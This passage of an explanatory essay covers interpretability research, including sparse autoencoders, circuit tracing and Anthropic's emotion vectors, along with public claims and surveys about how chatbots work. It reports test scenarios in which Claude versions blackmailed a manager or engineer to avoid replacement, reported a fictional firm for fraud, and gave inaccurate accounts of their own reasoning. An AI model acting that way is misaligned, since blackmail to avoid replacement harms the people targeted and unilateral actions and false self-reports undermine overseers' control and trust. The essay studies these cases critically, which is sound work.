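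Finding a trace helpful also made people less critical. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and 55.8% of those judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and were right 66.7% of the time.

### Formats that people like and formats that help

Better presentation can make a reasoning trace easier to follow. Felder and colleagues turned traces into interactive diagrams and tested them on 18 people. Participants described the model's written strategy better with the diagrams than with the raw text, and found the task easier. They were no better at judging whether the answer was right. With the raw text, 17 of 18 judged correctly, compared with 17 and 16 with the two kinds of diagram, though the problems were easy, which left little room for improvement. One participant said that confidence "comes from understanding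 how it got this result", but the diagrams could only help people understand what the model had written.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for reasoning traces, all written by GPT-5. The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors the researchers had planted in some traces and chose the format they liked best.

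| Format | Favourite of | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A reusable template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The majority result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

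Lim and colleagues emphasise the mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them. Plans were the most popular format, but people who saw them missed many errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms as people who saw plain steps. However, only two more people chose plans than plain steps (13 versus 11). The difference in finding errors is much larger, but it also rests on few judgements because each participant looked for errors in only one problem.

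The planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, which a careful reader can spot in the text. No format could have helped participants notice that the trace left out a professor's hint, or that a model had added 36 and 59 without carrying the 1.

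## Public claims about interpretability research

Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude and found that its account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told two governments that the insides of AI models were no longer a mystery. In a November letter to President Biden, the firm wrote that supporters of safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without saying what the advancements were.

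The firm repeated the sentence in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, and one of its partners, Martin Casado, made the same claim at a US Senate forum. The Lords submission, a16z's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, argued for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. It praised open source as an "unbounded laboratory" for academics and warned that Britain could fall behind China. The black-box sentence supported this argument because it included the claim that the advancements ensured "the integrity of open-source code models", but researchers who download a model get billions of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

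Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false", according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* from If Anyone Builds It. Lovely's *Lies and deception* also quotes him calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado later conceded that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the statement "clearly incorrect". Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta, also signed the letter, and his name would have suggested to government readers that an expert had checked the science.

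If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of human extinction from AI, reported no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Stressing how little anyone understands about AI serves the book's argument, but two of the people behind the claim agree that it was false.

The best-known advance at the time was a method called the sparse autoencoder. In October 2023, a month before the letter, Anthropic had published results from applying it to a language model with one layer, whereas commercial models have dozens.

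### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers. Researchers would like each number to stand for one thing, but most are active for many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept is spread over many numbers that it shares with other concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

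Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They ran text through Claude, recorded its activity about halfway through the layers, and trained a second, much simpler network on the recordings. Claude's own parameters stayed the same. The second network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each recording *x* by adding up a few of them:

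*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is how active the feature is (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ (*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt recording. The second penalises activity, so the network tends to use few features at a time. The value of λ sets the balance between the two.

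Suppose the recording has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The network can rebuild the recording exactly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours 5C. As in this example, a dictionary can have more features than the recording has numbers. The largest of Anthropic's dictionaries had about 34 million features.

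### How a feature gets a name and a test

The training doesn't specify concepts such as bridges or bugs, so a feature starts with a label like 34M/31164353, the kind of neutral label McDermott recommended. To name a feature, researchers read the texts in which it is most active. Nearly all the top texts for this one mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Because there were millions of features, the team had to have another language model name most of them.

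Templeton and colleagues checked the names of four features by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 pieces of text for each. The text fitted the name well when a feature was strongly active, but less well when it was weakly active. At weak activity, for example, the Golden Gate feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had chosen these four because they were easy to interpret. Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, worried about naming features after their strongest examples, since a name that fits the top twenty texts may not describe the feature's other uses.

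Misses are also hard to check for. A feature could be active only when the bridge comes up and still be inactive in half the texts about it. The team had no rigorous way to measure how often this happened, though the feature was strongly active on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

Interventions are a better test because they show whether the model uses the feature. The researchers fixed the Golden Gate feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on many kinds of programming error. When they turned it up, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they turned it down, Claude predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there. Both results fit the name "code error", and they could easily have contradicted it if the name were wrong.

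Researchers can force a feature far above its normal range to see what it can do, but to learn what it did in an ordinary answer, they have to suppress activity that was already there. *If Anyone Builds It* describes such a test by the research lab Transluce, on a small Meta model that ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Some of the most active places in the model usually respond to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

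### How much of the model the features cover

Templeton and colleagues state that their features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the recorded activity, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. The recordings came from one point in the model, so the figure doesn't cover the other layers. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and they thought finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than it took to train Claude.

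The team classed many of the features it found as dead, meaning they were inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company found "over 30 million features" in this model. That figure matches the size of the largest dictionary only if dead features are included. Even if the three dictionaries had no features in common, which is unlikely, their live features would total about 16 million. Amodei adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so his main point, that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them, still holds. If anything, the fraction is smaller than his figure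 implies.

### Golden Gate Claude

Two days after the paper, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. A love story it wrote was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

This was a good public demonstration because users could see that the feature affected Claude's behaviour, whereas visitors to Stable Attribution could not see whether a "source" had affected a picture. The post correctly states that Anthropic had neither told Claude to pretend nor retrained it.

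The wider claims are harder to judge from the demonstration. The post, which Anthropic filed under "Product", announces that "in the 'mind' of Claude, we found millions of concepts", but it omits the paper's coverage figures. It describes the intervention as a "precise, surgical change". The change was precise in that it targeted one feature, but the resulting model brought up a bridge in most of its answers. The post concludes more modestly that Anthropic is "beginning to understand how large language models really work", and it warns that the model is "a research demonstration only" and might behave in jarring ways. The warning covers strange answers, but not how much of Claude remained unexplained.

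### How circuit tracing works

Knowing which features are active doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, introduced a method for drawing these connections:

1. Researchers build a substitute for part of the model. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the multi-layer perceptrons, blocks that do much of the processing in each layer. The substitute does this with sparse features that people can try to name.
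2. They run a prompt and note which features are active. Wherever the substitute fails to match the original, the software adds an "error node" to stand for the difference.
3. The software calculates how strongly each active feature, error node and word of the prompt directly affects every later feature and the possible next words. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the page for a free version of the software, calls the result an attribution graph.
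4. People study the graph, name the features and group those that seem to belong together.
5. They change features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose the graph shows that the word "Austin" gets 6 units of direct support from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and 2 from an error node. The graph then leaves a fifth of that support unexplained, because the error node shows that something in the model favoured "Austin" without identifying what it was.

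The method also leaves out much of the model's attention, the part that determines which earlier words the model draws information from. According to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the graphs show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model drew on that word. They are hard to read when a feature suppresses an output, and they give satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. Published examples are therefore weak evidence of what the method would find for a random prompt.

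### What "tracing the thoughts" meant

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presented its interpretability work to the public. The post compares the method to a microscope and describes what Claude "thinks" and "plans". It also has some of the clearest caveats in any company's publicity. Near the top, Anthropic writes that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Later, it says that even on short, simple prompts the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", and that some of what the method shows may be a product of the tools. It adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

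In one of the best results, Claude was given a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line, though the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed those features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they put in "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. "Planning" is a reasonable word for what happened in this poem, because the result contradicted the researchers' guess and changing the features changed the ending.

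The post's summary makes the broader claim that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", and doesn't mention rhyme until the next sentence. Evidence that a model picks rhymes in advance doesn't establish whether it plans other writing, such as an email.

In another result, Claude described a calculation when asked for the cosine of a large number, but the researchers' tools revealed "no evidence at all of that calculation having occurred". The tools capture only a fraction of Claude's computation, so the calculation could have taken place in the rest. The researchers had better evidence in a related case, where Claude was given a hint about the answer and its graph showed it working backwards from the hint to steps that would lead there.

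Retellings strengthened the microscope metaphor. IBM's headline, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, goes well beyond anything in the post. Anthropic was more careful two months later, when it released tools for outsiders. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes graphs that "(partially) reveal the steps a model took internally", with "partially" stating the main limitation.

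Outsiders can't repeat experiments on Claude because its parameters are secret, but the release lets them try the method on models with public parameters. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. The later Eiffel Tower study also shows a weakness in the method, because the substitute network matched the model less well on the edited fact, which was what the researchers wanted to understand.

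### Claude's "functional emotions"

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found patterns for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that these patterns affected what the model did. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. Then they recorded Claude's activity as it read the stories:

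emotion vector = average activity for one emotion − average activity across all emotions

If each recording had two numbers, and recordings from stories about desperation averaged (5, 2) while those from stories in general averaged (3, 2), the "desperate" vector would be the difference, (2, 0). The team also removed patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text.

To test the vectors, the researchers changed only the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken in a prompt. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The researchers also had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, that increase would mean Claude chose the activity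 about 77% of the time over one it had previously chosen equally often. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points.

The result that drew the most attention came from a test in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that a manager is about to replace it and is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of these tests. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely behaves this way.

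These are interventions, so Anthropic had good grounds to say that the patterns influence behaviour. It is less certain that "desperate" is the right name for the pattern. The name comes from the word used in the prompts for the stories, but desperate characters are usually also short of time, money or options. The vector made "desperate" more likely, along with words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors probably still reflect some accidental properties of the stories. To explain a particular blackmail message, they would also have to remove the pattern from that run and check whether Claude still wrote it.

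Both versions say clearly that the findings don't show that Claude feels anything. The paper stresses that functional emotions "may work quite differently from human emotions". It found no sign of a lasting emotional state, because the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a story character's. The post lists this among its other findings. But it also argues that "anthropomorphic reasoning is essential" for understanding how such models behave, and that reasoning about them as if they had emotions may be advisable in some cases.

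That advice may well help an engineer predict what a model will do. It is riskier for a user who reads that Claude was "desperate" and has no list of vectors to consult. InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) told its readers, mostly software developers, that the study had found "specific brain activity patterns". The original post referred to artificial "neurons", in quotation marks.

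### Random networks and simpler tools

By 2026, sparse autoencoders had lost some of their appeal among researchers. One reason was a finding that they produce features that look meaningful even when trained on an untrained network with random parameters. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion from early 2025, calls this the "dead salmon" result, after a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics seemed to show activity in a dead fish.

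If a random network yields a feature that is active on texts about bridges, finding such a feature in Claude doesn't show that Claude has learned a concept of bridges. Texts about bridges share words, and even random calculations can preserve that pattern. A persuasive name for a feature is therefore weak evidence on its own. This objection applies less to results like the code-error feature, where changing the feature's activity changed the output in a way consistent with its name.

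One participant in the discussion replied that Anthropic's first paper on the subject had already included random networks as a comparison. He had also found a feature that tracked a word's position in the text, which he thought a random network would not produce. He said he agreed with Leo Gao of OpenAI, and conceded that the field might have gone wrong, but not for any reason given in the paper that reported the finding.

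In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool, at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A linear probe learns one direction from examples that people have sorted into harmful and harmless. In a conversation titled *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda (2025) discussed the declining enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders and a shift from seeking complete understanding to solving particular problems.

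Templeton and colleagues had reached a conclusion more favourable to sparse autoencoders in 2024. They made probes from a handful of examples and found them harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features, and mostly useless for steering the model. The two results are compatible, because a probe needs someone who knows what to look for and has enough examples of it, while a sparse autoencoder can find things nobody was looking for. But a company that wants to tell users whether a model has recognised a harmful request may do better with a probe, which is also cheaper.

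*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveyed at length what the field had yet to work out. It appeared in January 2025, more than a year after a16z's letter, and its many co-authors included Nanda and two of Anthropic's leading interpretability researchers.

### Research posts as promotion

On the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Casper (2024) accused Anthropic in *EIS XIII* of overselling its research. He had listed ten things the paper might do, and he thought it did three. He called the experiments brilliant but complained that they were hand-picked and that nobody had compared the method with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. He suggested that a fairer test would measure how well sparse autoencoders could make a fixed list of edits, such as those of Meng and colleagues. He was beginning to wonder whether "safety washing" explained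 the research better than practical safety work did.

Casper also suggested that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to a16z's claim. Commenters objected that Anthropic had never called the problem solved. The paper says it is "unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about", and one commenter thought a16z had lied. Casper accepted much of this, but replied that when people in government believe the problem is solved, "we have to ask where this misconception came from".

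The dates make his explanation hard to confirm. A paper from May 2024 can't have influenced a letter from November 2023. Anthropic's October 2023 announcement could have, but a16z never said which advances it meant. The firm also wanted to argue against regulation, which gave it its own reasons to say the problem was solved.

Anthropic's page about Claude's emotions has a "Try Claude" button at the top. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller argues that each such paper makes two claims at once: that the researchers have found a certain mechanism, and that the company can therefore understand and control its product. She doesn't accuse Anthropic of inventing results, but readers can easily take evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second. For example, finding that the "desperate" vector raises the rate of blackmail doesn't show that Anthropic knows about other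 patterns that do the same.

She also points out that the companies have access that outsiders lack. *Scaling Monosemanticity* doesn't reveal the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and leaves the units off some graphs, partly for competitive reasons. Other researchers can assess such a paper's reasoning but have to take its measurements on trust.

### The "black box myth"

Critics also make the opposite complaint, that companies exaggerate how mysterious their models are. They usually cite Amodei's essay, in which he writes that when a generative AI system summarises a document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it chooses one word over another, and that this ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability."

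Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted both men in June 2025 and called it an "indisputable truth" that AI companies don't know exactly why or how their models work. To explain the problem, its reporters asked ChatGPT, which replied that the process behind its responses was "largely opaque". An OpenAI employee confirmed this, which was a sensible check because the chatbot's answer alone would have been poor evidence.

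In *The Black Box Myth* (Tech Policy Press), Salvaggio (2025) argues that describing AI as a black box "cultivates useful confusion about what can and cannot be known". He discusses a blackmail test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer in 84% of its responses. Axios wrote that Anthropic didn't know why its machine "went rogue and malicious". Salvaggio replies that the testers had supplied a threat, a secret and only two options, so the model produced text that suited the scenario. In another test, Claude reported a fictional drug company for fraud after the researchers had told it to "act boldly in service of your values". Reading the prompts is enough to explain much of both outputs.

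He is right that the prompt is part of the explanation, and anyone can test its effect by changing it. But he goes too far when he writes that the model simply "followed statistical patterns shaped by the prompt" and that "we know how that part works". Every output follows statistical patterns, including the 16% of responses without blackmail, so this doesn't explain why the model blackmailed in some responses and not in others. The experiments with the "desperate" vector at least identify something inside a later model that changes how likely blackmail is. SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* observes that the people who insist we understand language models are often their harshest critics. Critics, too, can claim to know more about an output than they have measured.

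Salvaggio acknowledges that Amodei describes the research problem accurately. Amodei's essay is less consistent about how far the research has come. He writes that nobody knows why a model picks its words, but also that a year earlier "we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network" and "today we can". He hopes for something like an MRI scan that reliably finds faults in AI models, expects it within five to ten years, and gives Anthropic the goal of detecting "most model problems" by 2027. He also says that the company will try to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for decisions. A bank that has to explain why it refused a customer a mortgage would be an obvious buyer, and would need to know whether the explanation covered the whole reason or only the part that the method can detect.

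Salvaggio's most useful distinction is between interpretability and transparency. Nobody can yet read most of a model's computation, but companies know what instructions they give their chatbots, what data they train on and how they filter users' messages, and they could publish all of it. Elon Musk promised that his chatbot Grok would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". According to Salvaggio, Grok was distinctive because of a line in its hidden instructions to "provide truthful and based insights". Users would have learned more about why Grok sounded the way it did from that line than from a map of the model's internal features.

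## What people believe about how models work

People already have some idea of how a chatbot works when they encounter a company's explanation. In the United States, the most common idea is that chatbots look answers up. Surveys can measure how widespread such beliefs are, but they can't easily identify where the beliefs came from, because films, news reports and years of using search engines could produce the same beliefs as product descriptions.

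### Looking up the answer

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. They weighted the answers to represent the adult population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. One question asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses the institute's public dataset, gives the answers:

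| What the AI is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database. People have little chance to correct this belief by using a chatbot, since an answer looks the same however the system produced it.

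Respondents knew much more about what chatbots do than about how they work. 86% said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But only 39% knew that AI learns to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written rules for it and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

The wording may have made the public look more mistaken than it is. The correct option calls the process "guessing", which may have put off people who think chatbots' answers are too good to be guesses. The four shares add up to 100%, so the figures don't show how many people didn't know. People who had seen a chatbot search the web might also have picked the database as the closest option, and they would have been partly right.

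The belief that chatbots copy their answers from a database makes a word like "source" in product language seem to need no explanation. If a chatbot did copy each answer from a record, naming the record would fully explain the answer, and a reader would have no reason to ask whether a cited page had affected it.

The blog post infers that people who hold this belief are likely to trust chatbots too much, but its survey didn't measure trust. Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans who had come across AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, and only 6% trusted them a lot. Those figures don't suggest that nearly half the country regards AI answers as verified facts. It would be better to test whether people who chose the database answer were also less likely to know that AI can make things up. The post's survey asked about this too, and 51% knew it, while 21%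 thought a "hallucination" meant that the AI was creating images in its mind. The post doesn't compare the two sets of answers, though the data would allow it.

Pew's survey *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measured familiarity with AI rather than understanding of how it works. Between 17 and 23 February, Pew asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and 3% named search engines. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI was 48%, up from 26% in 2022. About half of adults used chatbots, and 18% of all adults were very or extremely confident in their ability to do so. The Searchlight results suggest that many confident users don't understand how chatbots work.

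### Whether the public thinks chatbots are conscious

The best-known survey on this subject found that 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. According to the University of Waterloo, Clara Colombatto, a psychologist there, and Steve Fleming of University College London surveyed a stratified sample of 300 people in the United States. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* said that most people believe such models have conscious experiences "just like humans". But participants answered on a scale from 1 to 100, and Colombatto explained in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* that the 67% included everyone from people who attributed "a little bit of consciousness" to people who thought ChatGPT was as conscious as a human.

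A larger survey seems to contradict this. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked a nationally representative group of 825 US adults how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, defined as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among these adults and 1% among 582 AI researchers.

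The two results may be compatible. Someone who sees a 5% chance that ChatGPT is conscious might well avoid the lowest point on a scale from 1 to 100, and would then count towards the 67%. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) similarly counts 91% of its 123 respondents as accepting that AI consciousness is possible. That includes everyone except the 9% who chose "completely unlikely" on a five-point scale, even those who chose the next point up.

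It is also unclear what people mean by such answers. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that a person who calls a chatbot conscious may be speaking figuratively, stating a literal belief or expressing something in between, as in make-believe.

### Six misconceptions

Lin sorts common errors about language models into six kinds. Each starts from something true, and two of them are pairs of opposite errors.

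| Misconception | What is true in it | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Their first training teaches them to predict the next token | It ignores later training and the tools that products add |
| Models give the average of the internet | They learn probabilities from a huge body of text | Bland answers often result from settings and prompts that a company chose |
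| Models just memorise their training data | They can reproduce some of it | Most outputs aren't copies |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | Their parameters don't change during a conversation, but a product may store information separately | It confuses the parameters, the current conversation and stored profiles |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge |
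| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | It treats skill as proof of a mind, or the lack of a mind as proof that there is no skill |

Lin drew the taxonomy from research, public debate and publishers' policies rather than a poll, so it doesn't measure how many people make each error. "Guessing what words should come next" was the correct answer in the Searchlight survey, but under the taxonomy, a person who takes it as a complete explanation has the first misconception. Lin gives the example of a model that could query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored at most 0.44. The belief that AI looks answers up in a database was partly right for that system.

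### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of language models change what people believe about them. They recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI in November 2024 and randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos lasted less than five minutes and shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and a short account of how models learn from data. The remaining part presented language models as machines (how they generate text), as tools (which tasks they suit) or as companions (social partners with intentions of their own).

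Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering or reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that included intentions and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the overall average by about a third of a point. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't only repeating what they had heard. The other groups already gave models 4.47 for cognitive capacities, so the video added about half a point to a belief people mostly held before. The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings. Watching any of the three videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95, compared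 with 4.47 for no video), even though the videos gave quite different accounts.

People who saw a model as more humanlike didn't necessarily trust it more. Those who watched the companion video rated their trust in the model's outputs at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) similarly separates beliefs about a model's capacity for experience from beliefs about its intelligence, so a user could believe a chatbot has feelings and still doubt its facts.

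The effect on beliefs appeared again in an August 2025 study, which had 604 new participants and covered ten of the capacities. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with no significant difference between the four groups except when Theta's explanation contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had seen the machine video gave Theta's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall. The videos therefore affected people's stated beliefs about models more than their use of Theta's answers. Participants saw a single video and responded within minutes, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts or how years of mixed messages influence people.

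### Tests of product descriptions

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues tested descriptions closer to advertising than the videos Chen and colleagues made for their experiment. They wrote pitches of less than 80 words for 16 fictional products, each in a humanlike version and a plain one. They asked 954 people which product in a pair they would trust or which would give better results. Overall, people were no more likely to choose a product with a humanlike description. In the first round, however, people chose recommendation software and personal assistants more often when these were described as knowing or deciding things, so the effect may depend on the product and the wording.

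In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 participants, a representative sample of US adults. Some participants also saw Google's own explanation of how the feature works, which listed advantages and disadvantages and stated that "high quality web results" significantly reduce problems such as hallucination. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust or on willingness to share the answer, but it increased both among people who had never used generative AI. This is plausible because newcomers have the least experience to compare with a company's account, but the result comes from one subgroup and needs to be replicated.

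Neither experiment measured what people thought the software was doing. The experiment that displayed five seconds of "thinking" didn't either, since it measured how people rated the chatbot. No published study seems to have shown people a real attribution tool, such as Stable Attribution or ProRata's bar, and asked them how the output was produced. The claim that such products cause misconceptions is reasonable but still an inference.

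### Reading too much into a clear explanation

An accurate explanation can also leave people with a false belief. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave explanations of simple disease-prediction models to 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about something the explanation showed, and the second was about something it left out, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

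One kind of explanation was a chart of how a patient's predicted risk would change with two measurements, such as body mass index and glucose. The second statement was that these two measurements mattered most, but the chart couldn't show this because the model used seven.

Participants judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time for these charts, compared with 50% for a description of the model's structure. They were much worse at recognising what the charts left out. People who read too much into an explanation were also more confident than people who saw its limits. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations to understand are the most likely to mislead, but their evidence for this is mixed. People over-read the charts more than they over-read counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have altered a prediction. But in the main analysis,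 they over-read the charts no more than the description of the model's structure, which they had found hardest to understand.

These models sorted patients into high and low risk and generated nothing, but the mistake is familiar. If Stable Attribution had used the accurate label "most similar images", some visitors would probably still have taken the images for sources. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that users made the same mistake, treating highlighted parts of an input as causes when the model didn't rely on them.

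### Reasons, links and wrong answers

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and those reasons can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from an AI whose answers the researchers had prepared. The answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it.

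Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. People who saw links followed right answers more often and wrong ones less often. People also followed wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. Chen and colleagues later varied consistency systematically and found that people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones.

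Other experiments suggest that links are less helpful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Since participants chose whether to check, the bad citations may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. Li and Aral likewise found that broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones.

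These findings can all be true, because Kim and colleagues counted how often people followed wrong answers, while the other two teams asked how much people trusted what they read. A link may only reassure readers who don't open it, even if it helps those who do and find that the page doesn't match the answer.

### Other possible causes

The Searchlight survey contains some indirect evidence about where the database belief comes from. Regular users chose the database about as often as the public as a whole, and 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot. If labels inside the products were the main cause, the belief should be more common among people who see them. Advertising and news reports could still have reached everyone else.

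Habits from web search are at least as plausible a cause. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a 2008 study in which undergraduates pictured the internet as a "huge information resource" and had no sense of the infrastructure behind it. That was long before chatbots became popular. Typing a question into ChatGPT feels much like typing one into a search engine, and Lin also cites research showing that users confuse generating text with searching for it.

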